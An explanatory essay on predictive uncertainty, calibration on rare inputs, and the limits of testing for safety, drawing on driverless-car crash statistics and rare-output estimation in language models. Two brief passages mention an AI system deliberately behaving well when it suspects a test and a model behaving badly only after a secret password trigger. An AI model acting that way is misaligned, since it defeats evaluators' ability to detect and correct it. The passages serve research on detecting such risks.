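# Predictive uncertainty on rare and unfamiliar inputs, and what it can guarantee about safety

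## What predictive uncertainty, calibration and the tail mean

Predictive uncertainty is the uncertainty in a single prediction of a machine-learning system, usually expressed as a probability. A program that reads photographs of the retina might output an 80% chance of disease for one patient and a 30% chance for another. Rudner and Toner (2024) explain in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that such numbers are useful in practice because a doctor would probably treat a patient with a 30% chance of disease differently from one with a 0.1% chance, even though neither patient is likely to have it.

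For safety, a system's confidence matters most on inputs that were rare or absent in the training data. A system can be right on almost all inputs and still be confidently wrong on the few where an error does serious harm. If its confidence dropped on those inputs, people could catch the errors in time. Bayesian statistics offers a method that can, in principle, lower confidence on such inputs.

### Averaging over models

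Bayesian inference begins with a set of candidate models, each of which turns an input x into probabilities for the outcome y. Every model has a prior probability, its weight before any data come in. The training data D then shift the weights towards the models under which those data were more probable. The new weights are the posterior:

p(model | D) = p(model) × p(D | model) / p(D)

The forecast for a new input is the average of all the models' forecasts, with the posterior probabilities as weights. This average is the predictive distribution:

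p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, model) × p(model | D), where the sum runs over all models

Suppose two models, A and B, have equal priors, and the training data are three times as probable under A as under B, so the posterior is 75% for A and 25% for B. On a familiar sort of scan, both models give "healthy" a probability of 95%, and so does their weighted average. On an unusual scan, A still gives 95% but B gives 15%, and the average falls to 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 75%. Bayesian uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs largely because models that agree where there are data may disagree where there are none. If A and B happen to make the same wrong prediction on the unusual scan, the average is that same prediction, with the same confidence.

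Realizability is the assumption that the true data-generating process is among the candidate models and has nonzero prior probability, however small. The failure of this assumption is called misspecification. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, concede that assuming a correct set of models means neglecting the risk of misspecification, but they think this is to some extent unavoidable because nobody can conclude much from data without assuming something.

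In a neural network, a "model" is one setting of all the parameters, so the sum over models becomes an integral over every possible setting. Nobody can compute that integral exactly for a modern network, so practitioners approximate it. Rudner and Toner note that the result is then no longer guaranteed to represent the model's uncertainty accurately.

### Chance and ignorance

A 50% forecast can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, as in a coin toss, where even the best available model of the coin gives 50%. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast the coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure of the answer, but can find it in a dictionary.

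The predictive distribution is the same in both cases, because averaging hides the difference. The usual way to recover it is to compare the average with its ingredients. Entropy measures the spread of a forecast: one bit for an even choice between two outcomes, zero for certainty. The entropy of the averaged forecast splits into two parts:

total uncertainty = average entropy of the individual models' forecasts + remainder

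The remainder, called mutual information, measures how much the models disagree and is the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty. For a coin known to be fair, only one model is left and its forecast has one bit of entropy, the same as the overall forecast, so the remainder is zero. For "kichwa" there are two models, each certain of a different answer. Each model's entropy is zero, so the whole bit is epistemic.

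Not all researchers accept this way of dividing uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, uses a case with the same structure as "kichwa" to show that two definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. Only two models remain plausible in that case, so epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement between models, but close to its minimum if it depends on how many models remain plausible. What counts as chance rather than ignorance also depends on the analysis. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict the result correctly more than 50% of the time.

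More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but only if they come from the right inputs. The common description of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove omits this condition. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example with two possible inputs, 0 and 1, in which all training data come from input 0. The labels at input 0 are fair coin flips, and the label at input 1 equals a hidden bit that has no influence on anything at input 0. A forecaster therefore has one bit of epistemic uncertainty about the label at input 1. More examples from input 0 don't reduce that uncertainty, however many there are, while a single example from input 1 removes it.

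### Calibration, on average and case by case

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should turn out right. To measure departures from this, they sort predictions into bins by confidence, compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and weight each gap by the bin's share of the predictions. The sum is the expected calibration error (ECE):

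ECE = Σ (number of predictions in bin / total number) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

For high-risk uses they also give the maximum calibration error, which is simply the largest gap in any bin.

Both measures describe averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that assigns everyone in a group a 60% probability of having cancer. The classifier is calibrated if exactly 60% of them have it. But the group could consist of one half in which everybody has cancer and another in which 20% do, so 60% would be too low for the first half and too high for the second.

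One remedy is multicalibration, which requires approximate calibration within every group from a large collection, including overlapping groups. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues proposed it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). Its use for rare inputs is limited because the groups must be large enough and someone must specify them in advance. The method needs more labelled examples as the smallest group shrinks, and *Clustered Calibration* (2025) notes that it may overlook groups outside the specified collection.

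Calibration at a single input would be better still, and it is what a patient wants from a diagnosis. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, proved that no test on finite data can verify it for non-random forecasts of a continuous quantity. An exact input, such as one particular photograph, usually occurs at most once in a data set, and one outcome cannot confirm or refute a whole distribution. If a forecaster sometimes passes a test, it would pass at least as often under some other possible distribution of outcomes for which its forecasts are badly wrong. Further assumptions, such as that similar inputs have similar outcomes, can make verification possible, but they are hard to check and help less as inputs become more complex.

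### Three things called the tail

Writers on safety use "tail" for rare inputs, for inputs from outside the training distribution and for rare outcomes. On its own, the word is best kept for rare inputs, those that the training distribution produces, but seldom. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) describes object classes that occur so rarely in a driving data set that a detector may never be as accurate on them as on common classes.

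An out-of-distribution input is very unlikely under the training distribution or lies outside its support, the set of inputs the distribution can produce. That boundary is difficult to draw for real images or text. Abrecht and colleagues note that many detection data sets contain no electric scooter riders, and that a detector trained on them would generally label a rider as a pedestrian.

In Young's construction, the two respond differently to more training data. If one training example in a thousand comes from input 1, about 90% of the epistemic uncertainty at input 1 remains on average after 100 examples, about 37% after 1,000, and almost none after 10,000. An input that is ten times rarer needs about ten times as much data for the same reduction. If no training example ever comes from input 1, more data never reduces the epistemic uncertainty there.

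Trained networks can confuse rare inputs with foreign ones. *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) examined image classifiers that had also been trained on unrelated pictures to give low confidence to anything foreign. When every class had the same number of training images, the networks' internal representations of foreign pictures were well separated from those of every class. When horses and ships were rare in training, their representations overlapped heavily with those of foreign pictures. Low confidence from such a network could therefore mean that an input is rare or that it is foreign, and the two need different remedies.

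Rare outcomes are a separate matter from rare inputs, because an ordinary input can lead to an extreme loss. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) formalizes the idea as the probability that a numerical measure of safety falls below a threshold. How much rare outcomes matter depends on how fast their probability falls as their size grows. The essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* gives the example of a fire insurer that receives a claim of around N million dollars once every N^1.5 months. If that is the density of claims by size, every claim is finite but the expected claim is infinite, so any fixed premium income is too small. Readers correctly objected that real insurers cap their liability, which makes the expectation finite. But large claims still matter, because under the same law with a high cap, about half of the expected loss comes from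 claims above a quarter of the cap.

### A million inputs

A hypothetical classifier receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 999,000 are common and 1,000 are rare. Its confidence and accuracy are both 99.9% on the common inputs. On the rare inputs, its confidence is 99% but its accuracy is 60%.

| | Common inputs | Rare inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 999,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Confidence | 99.9% | 99% | 99.9% |
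| Accuracy | 99.9% | 60% | 99.86% |
| Errors | 999 | 400 | 1,399 |
| Contribution to ECE | 0 | 0.00039 | 0.00039 |
| Cost if every error costs 1 | 999 | 400 | 1,399 |
| Cost if a rare error costs 1,000 | 999 | 400,000 | 400,999 |

The rare group has a gap of 39 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, but it makes up only 0.1% of the inputs, so it adds only 0.001 × 0.39 = 0.00039 to the calibration error. The classifier is excellent by the usual standards, even though this group produces 29% of its errors.

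The maximum calibration error, computed with ten equal bins, also misses the problem. Confidences of 99% and 99.9% both fall in the top bin, where the common inputs far outnumber the rare ones, so the largest gap is again 0.00039. Detecting the 39-point gap on the rare inputs would require much narrower bins or measuring the rare group separately.

So far every error has counted equally, as in ordinary training. Abrecht and colleagues contrast this with safety engineering, which typically multiplies how often a situation arises by how severe the harm is. If an error on a rare input does 1,000 times as much harm as one on a common input, the rare group accounts for 99.8% of the total harm. If the stated confidences were accurate, there would be ten errors on the rare inputs, and the total harm would equal that of 10,999 errors on common inputs, about a thirty-sixth of the real figure.

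### When to ask a person

A system need not answer every time. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, survey models that can withhold a prediction and pass the case to a human expert, an idea that goes back at least to work by C. K. Chow in 1970. If p is the probability that the prediction is right, L the cost of an error and c the cost of asking a person, the rule is:

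abstain when (1 − p) × L > c

With L = 1 and c = 0.2, the system answers only when p is at least 80%. Asking can also cause harm. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes robotaxis that stopped where they were to avoid a possible crash and blocked emergency crews.

Chow's rule minimises expected cost provided that p is the true probability. Suppose that asking a person costs 20 in the million-input example, that the person makes no mistakes, and that it is known which inputs carry the high cost. On a rare input, the classifier states a 1% probability of error, which gives an expected cost of 10. That is less than 20, so the system answers. But the true probability of error is 40%, which gives an expected cost of 400, so the system should have asked. Referring all 1,000 rare inputs would have reduced the total cost from 400,999 to 20,999. The system makes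 the same mistake whenever asking costs between 10 and 400. Overconfidence therefore makes the rule fail on the inputs where it was supposed to help, and applying the rule does not reveal the error.

A confidence threshold would partly solve this problem. The classifier's confidence is too high on rare inputs but still lower than on common ones, so a threshold at 99.5% would separate the two groups perfectly. But someone would have to find that threshold from labelled cases. A random test sample of 10,000 inputs would provide very little evidence for choosing it, because the sample contains only about ten rare inputs, with four errors among them, and ten errors on common inputs.

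On real data, even the ranking of answers by confidence can fail. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested abstention on five data sets in which classifiers had learned a misleading shortcut. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Many patients with that condition already have a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube and tend to miss untreated patients. As the systems abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five data sets, but accuracy on the worst-served group did not always rise. It fell in a task of judging hair colour from photographs of celebrities, because errors in that group had higher confidence than correct answers. In a language task, abstaining on half of all inputs raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. Training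 for similar accuracy in every group largely fixed the problem, but that training needs group labels.

### What a safety guarantee claims

Safety engineers have settled definitions of safety, and Koopman and Widen set out the main ones for vehicles. In the standard ISO 26262, safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Under UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, a system is safe if the risk that remains after mitigation is acceptable as defined by its safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A guarantee in this sense is a limit on expected harm, or on the probability of a particular harm, that holds under stated conditions.

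Average accuracy doesn't measure how severe the errors are. In the example, an accuracy of 99.86% means about 1,400 errors, but it doesn't determine which inputs they fall on. If all 1,399 errors are on common inputs, their total severity is 1,399. If the model gets every rare input wrong and the remaining 399 errors are on common inputs, the total is 1,000,399, more than 700 times as much at the same accuracy.

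An average also holds only for the mix of inputs that produced it. If a new hospital or a change of season raises the share of rare inputs from 0.1% to 10%, the same classifier's accuracy drops to 95.9%. That decline might look modest, but the cost per million inputs rises a hundredfold, to about 40 million. For a guarantee to hold after such a shift, it needs a limit either on how much the mix can change or on the harm for rare inputs.

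## Driverless cars and rare failures: what testing can show

The most direct evidence about rare failures is a count of them over many trials. Driverless cars make a good test case because US regulators require companies to report crashes, and the results can be compared with human drivers. Human drivers set a high standard for avoiding deaths, because Americans drove about 92 million miles for every road death in 2013.

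### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. By the usual convention, a clean record rules out every p that would have given such a record less than a 5% chance. The largest p that remains solves this equation:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so:

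p ≈ 3/n

A thousand trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 0.3%. Showing that it is at most one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. Any failures raise the 95% upper limit on the rate, to about 4.7/n after one failure in n trials and 6.3/n after two.

The bound holds only if the trials resemble later use and the system stays the same. It also applies to the average failure rate over all inputs. In the earlier classifier example, where one input in a thousand is rare, 3,000 random trials would include about three rare inputs. Three trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% on rare inputs.

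### Hundreds of millions of miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applies this reasoning to cars, treating each mile as a trial. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven by people. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a driverless fleet would have to cover without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

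A perfect record is the most favourable case. If deaths occur, the more there are, the more precisely the death rate can be estimated. Estimating it to within 20% requires (1.96 / 0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At the human rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many. Showing that a fleet is slightly safer than human drivers is harder still. If its true death rate were 20% lower, 5 billion miles would give only an even chance of demonstrating the difference, and raising that chance to 80% would take 11 billion.

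| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To have an 80% chance of showing a rate that is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

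Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety with respect to deaths and injuries before cars went on sale. They called for other methods, such as simulation and pilot studies, and for regulation that adapts as evidence comes in.

### What driverless fleets have shown by 2026

Waymo, the largest US operator, says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in RAND's first calculation. Waymo collected most of this evidence while carrying passengers, after releasing the cars.

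Waymo's driving record is long enough to compare its injury rates with those of human drivers. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the rates are 0.01 and 0.21, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, far below 58, so chance can't explain the gap.

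The comparison with human drivers creates more doubt than the number of miles. Many human drivers' crashes go unreported, and Waymo's cars avoid some conditions, such as heavy snow. Waymo adjusts its benchmark for where its cars drive, but lacks the data to adjust for time of day. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), also found fewer crashes. It counted only those that a person would typically report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher, though on a small sample.

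It is not yet known whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. At the national human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 271.3 million miles would bring about three deaths. Waymo's record includes at least one. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo, was thrown into the path of another car, and died. This death counts because the human rate includes deaths regardless of fault. It puts the upper limit on Waymo's rate at about 1.75 per 100 million miles, and even a record without deaths would have put the limit at 1.10, just above the human rate. Waymo itself says that its mileage is still too low for a comparison of fatal crashes.

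How much longer it will take to show that driverless cars have a lower death rate than human drivers depends mainly on how much lower the rate is. RAND's figure of 11 billion miles is for a death rate 20% below the human one. If the rate were 80% lower, roughly in line with the reduction in Waymo's injury crashes, about 580 million miles of driving would have an 87% chance of bringing the upper limit on the death rate below the human rate. Waymo drove about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would reach 580 million around the end of 2027. The human rate used here is the national one, which is only a rough standard because it includes motorways and motorcycles.

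IIHS notes that the other US operators don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

These miles also may not all belong to one system. Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher whom Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that the RAND argument assumes a system and a pattern of use that don't change. Waymo pools miles from many software releases and from a growing service area. More than a third of its total dates from the first half of 2026. If an update introduces a new fault, the miles driven before it are no evidence against that fault.

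Crash rates can also miss a specific weakness. Waymo's cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights, and the company issued a software fix in November 2025. A year later, the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date of the fix. Waymo mentioned no collisions in its recall filing, so these failures would not appear in a count of crashes.

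### What the prior contributes

A Bayesian analysis turns the same record into a probability that the next trial fails. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After n clean trials, the posterior density is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. Its mean is the predictive probability of failure:

P(next trial fails | n clean trials) = 1/(n + 2)

With a uniform prior on the failure rate, the estimated chance of failure on the next trial is about 0.1% after a thousand clean trials. Before the first trial, the same prior implies a 50% chance of failure, which is far too high for a death in a car's first mile, so the prior is less neutral than it may look.

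Another prior might give a 50% probability to a system that never fails and spread the other 50% uniformly over failure rates from 0 to 1. After n clean trials, the probability that the system can fail at all is 1/(n + 2). If it can fail, the probability that it fails on the next trial is also 1/(n + 2), so the predictive probability of failure is the product, 1/(n + 2)². After a thousand clean trials, that is about one in a million, or about a thousandth of what the first prior gives from the same data.

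More careful analysis of the thousand trials can't settle the disagreement. A system with a failure probability of one in a million would pass all thousand 99.9% of the time, and a perfect system would always pass. For very small failure rates, the conclusion depends mostly on the prior.

Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Bev Littlewood and colleagues have developed conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this. Assessors state a few beliefs they can defend, without having to specify a complete prior, and then use whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable result. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) extended the method and applied it to driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

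A simple case shows how it works. Suppose the goal is to show that a car's death rate is no higher than the human rate, h. Before any road testing, the assessors give a probability θ to the car being at least ten times safer, with a rate of h/10 or less. They state no other belief. For a record without deaths, the worst prior puts all of θ at exactly h/10, because any lower rate would explain the clean record better and so raise confidence in the car. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above h, where the car fails the standard by the smallest margin and is hardest to tell from a safe one. After n miles without a death, confidence that the car meets the standard is then:

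confidence = θe^(−nh/10) / [θe^(−nh/10) + (1 − θ)e^(−nh)]

Setting this to 95%, with h at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, gives the distance required.

| Prior probability that the car is ten times safer | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | 0 |

If assessors start with even odds, the result is close to RAND's 275 million miles. If they start at 90% confidence, they need only 76 million miles, about a quarter as many, but that driving adds little evidence, moving the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. If they start at 95%, they need no road testing because they have already assumed the conclusion. If θ is zero, no distance is enough.

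Assessors using this method have to state the crucial assumption explicitly and justify it with other evidence, such as verification of the design. Zhao, Salako and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge can help substantially if a car's design supports strong expectations of safety before road testing. A prior with that support is better than an arbitrary one. But road testing can't show whether 90% was the right starting point, unless the cars do badly enough to refute it.

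Assessing a car whose software is being updated requires a different kind of model, one in which reliability can grow over time. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted such models to data on how often human drivers had to take over from Waymo's test cars during 51 months of software changes. They judged that the models could help in planning tests. But takeovers are much more common than deaths, and a fall in takeovers doesn't by itself establish a fall in deaths.

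### Rare outputs of language models

Developers can run a language model on far more test inputs than any fleet can drive miles, but the same arithmetic applies. They need about three billion random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing an output whose probability is one in a billion. If an output never appears, they can't tell whether its probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study ways to do better than random testing. They call the task low-probability estimation. It starts from a model M, a distribution D of inputs x, and a formal test C that returns 1 for the behaviour in question. The quantity to estimate is:

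P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D

In the experiments, small transformer models always output the highest-scoring next token (a word or part of a word), so all the randomness comes from the inputs. The behaviour being studied is the output of one particular token.

One family of estimators, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare output, samples them more often than D would, and then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose a model gives the target output whenever a certain word appears, and D includes that word in one input in a million. An estimator could include it in one input in ten and give each hit a weight of 1/100,000, since the word appears 100,000 times as often as it would under D. A thousand samples would yield about 100 hits, and 100 × 10^−5 / 1,000 gives the correct answer of one in a million.

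The other family, activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to a model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, then calculates how often that distribution would lead to the rare output, without looking for an input that triggers it. Wu and Hilton found that both families beat random sampling on their small transformers, and that importance sampling was the more accurate of the two.

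If importance sampling's search misses a trigger, its estimate will be too low, with no sign of the error. Extrapolation needs no search, but it can be wrong if the distribution doesn't have the assumed shape. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once. If each is active on 1% of inputs and they are independent, the probability is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40. But if a single cause activates all 20, the probability could be as high as 1%. An estimator would have to detect that dependence from inputs on which the catastrophe doesn't occur.

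The center's main proposal is to model the activations one layer at a time. The simplest version starts with a bell curve that describes the inputs. At each layer, it calculates the mean and correlations of the result and replaces the true distribution with a new bell curve that matches them. This discards information about the tails, where the rare event lies. A more refined version breaks activations into separate features, but its training objective may favour features that explain typical behaviour over those that reveal rare dangers. The center reports that its methods had not outperformed importance sampling.

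The center still considers the problem worth pursuing, because an AI system might deliberately behave well whenever it suspects a test, and testers might then never find an input that exposes it. An estimate based on the system's internal structure could, in principle, reveal a raised probability of harm without such an input. This approach would also require a formal test for catastrophic behaviour. Such a test is trivial for a single token, but the center says it doesn't yet know how to build one for large-scale harm.

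Later work tries to combine the two approaches. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces an estimator called GA-AMLS, which works on the activations of a model's final layer. A token ranks first when its score is higher than all others, so every rare output corresponds to a region in the space of activations. GA-AMLS is a splitting method, and such methods approach the region in stages. They can break an event with a probability of 10^−9 into nine steps that each have a probability of one in ten, estimate each step from a moderate number of samples and multiply the results. The experiments cover probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5.

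These estimators get harder to check as the probabilities shrink. By the same formula as for road deaths, measuring a probability of 10^−9 to within 20% by brute force takes about 96 billion inputs. For 10^−20, brute force is infeasible, so anyone who uses an estimator for probabilities that small has to trust that it works as well as it did on less extreme cases.

### Forecasting from the worst cases so far

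In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study the related question of what will happen when a model receives many more queries than its developers tested. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model produces a harmful response. They can measure this probability even when it is tiny, because a language model assigns a probability to any given response, even one that is never sampled.

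They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts a regular pattern for many distributions. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 10^−8 chance of a harmful response, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a 10^−4 chance. Multiplying the number of queries by 100 has halved the exponent. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of a million queries would have a 10^−2 chance, and the riskiest of 100 million a 10^−1 chance, or 10%.

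The forecasts were useful for up to about a thousand times as many queries as in the test, including forecasts of help with dangerous chemistry. They clearly improve on a zero-failure bound because developers can learn from near misses without waiting for a failure. But they depend on later queries coming from the same distribution and on the tail keeping its shape. The trend would give no warning of a model that behaves badly only after a secret password, unless a test query happened to contain the password.

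### The Tempe crash

A failure too rare for testing to find may still produce warning signs when it happens. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The car was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the system had recorded.

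| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's path |
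| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected her in good time, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and started a new prediction. Without those positions, it treated her as standing still. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. It didn't predict that she would cross in front of the car until 1.2 seconds before impact.

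Frequent changes of label are a sign of uncertainty, but this design did not pass that information on. The part of the system that predicted movement received only the current label, with no indication that the previous one had been different. A Bayesian tracker would have kept several possible labels, each with its own probability, and one shared record of positions. That record would have shown an object moving towards the car's lane, whatever the object was. There was enough time to use it, because 3.9 seconds before impact the car was about 243 feet away, and braking within the system's own limits would have stopped it in roughly 140 feet.

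Better tracking might not have been enough, because the software also suppressed braking for one second after it detected an emergency, while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to act. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms. After that second, the software calculated that it could no longer avoid a collision within its limits, so it only began to slow the car gently. The operator had been looking towards her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed.

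### Uncertainty about the next input

Testing can put an upper bound on a system's average failure rate, but it can't show which input the system will fail on next. An uncertainty estimate for each input might flag that input early enough for the system to slow down or ask for help.

Predictive uncertainty could also greatly reduce the testing needed to support a strong safety claim. Showing directly that harm occurs less than once in 100 million trials takes about 300 million trials without harm. Suppose instead that a system fails at most once in a million trials, and that its uncertainty flags at least 99% of the failures in time to prevent harm. Harm then occurs at most once in 100 million trials. Three million trials without a failure would support the first figure, and 300 staged failures, all flagged in time, would support the second. Each figure would have 95% confidence, so the two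 together would have at least 90%.

The weak point is that the staged failures have to be representative of the real ones, and engineers can stage only situations they have thought of. Stopping after a flag can also lead to crashes, as well as block emergency crews. In October 2025, according to Understanding AI, an SUV trying to get around a Waymo stopped in a freeway lane hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

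All this assumes that uncertainty rises on the inputs where a system fails. That assumption is easiest to check in a model small enough that its posterior can be calculated exactly.

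## Small models with exact answers: does uncertainty grow away from the data?

A neural network can be overconfident far from its training data either because its approximate posterior differs from the exact one or because the exact posterior is also overconfident. When a model is small enough that we can calculate the exact posterior, approximation error can't be the cause.

### One observation, two priors

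A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model that places a probability distribution over functions. Before any data come in, the function's values at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, here with mean zero. A kernel, k(x, x′), gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. When this covariance is high, we can learn a lot about the value at x′ from a measurement at x. The prior variance at x is k(x, x).

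Suppose there are n training inputs, each measured with noise of variance s². The variance of the function at a new input x* is then:

variance(x*) = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k*

K holds the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, k* holds those between x* and each training input, and I is the identity matrix. The first term is the prior variance, and the rest is the amount that the data remove. With a single observation at x₁, the formula needs no matrices:

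variance(x*) = k(x*, x*) − k(x*, x₁)² / (k(x₁, x₁) + s²)

We compare two kernels given one observation at x = 1 with a noise variance of 0.01. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel with length scale 1 is exp(−(x − x′)²/2). It depends only on the distance between inputs and describes smooth curves whose values at distant inputs are almost independent. The linear kernel, x × x′, describes straight lines through the origin with an unknown slope of variance 1.

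At x = 1, both kernels give a variance of 1 − 1/1.01 = 0.0099. At x = 3, the RBF kernel value is e⁻² = 0.135, so the variance is 1 − 0.0183/1.01 = 0.98. The linear kernel gives a variance of 9 − 9/1.01 = 0.089 at the same point.

| Input x | RBF: prior variance | RBF: after the observation | Linear: prior variance | Linear: after the observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (observed) | 1 | 0.0099 | 1 | 0.0099 |
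| 2 | 1 | 0.64 | 4 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.98 | 9 | 0.089 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 100 | 0.99 |

Under the RBF kernel, the observation removes less than 2% of the variance at x = 3. Under the linear kernel, it removes 99% of the variance at every input except zero, because one accurate measurement nearly determines the slope. The linear model's uncertainty falls as x moves from the observation toward zero, and it has no uncertainty at x = 0, although there is no measurement there.

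Which prior is better depends on the true function. Suppose the measurement was 1. At x = 3 the linear model predicts 2.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30, and the RBF model predicts 0.13 with a standard deviation of 0.99. If the true function levels off at 1, the linear model is wrong by 6.6 standard deviations and the RBF model by only 0.9. If it is f(x) = x, the linear model is almost right and the RBF model is wrong by 2.9 standard deviations, rising to ten at x = 10. The RBF model's uncertainty returns to the prior level away from the data, which helps only if the prior was wide enough to cover the true values there.

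The variance formula doesn't include the measured values, so a second measurement at x = 2 could contradict every plausible line through the first, and the linear model's variance at x = 3 would still fall from 0.089 to 0.018. Unless someone compares the model with the data, or uses the data to choose the kernel, misspecification doesn't affect this kind of uncertainty.

### When more data remove the warning

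D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, make the same point with a thought experiment. Suppose the only candidate functions are g and h, which differ at every input, and g generates the data within a limited range. Enough data will rule out h, leaving the posterior with no epistemic uncertainty inside or outside that range.

Bayesian inference has worked perfectly here, since g is the true function. But g can be true only for inputs where the task is defined. If someone feeds a photograph of a shirt to a classifier of handwritten digits, no digit is the correct output.

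This result differs from Young's earlier two-input example because the priors differ. In that example, epistemic uncertainty at one input remained however much data came from the other. Here, repeating the measurement at x = 1 a hundred times reduces the variance at x = 3 from 0.089 to 0.0009 under the linear kernel, because every measurement is also evidence about x = 3. Under the RBF kernel, the variance stays at 0.98 however many times the measurement is repeated.

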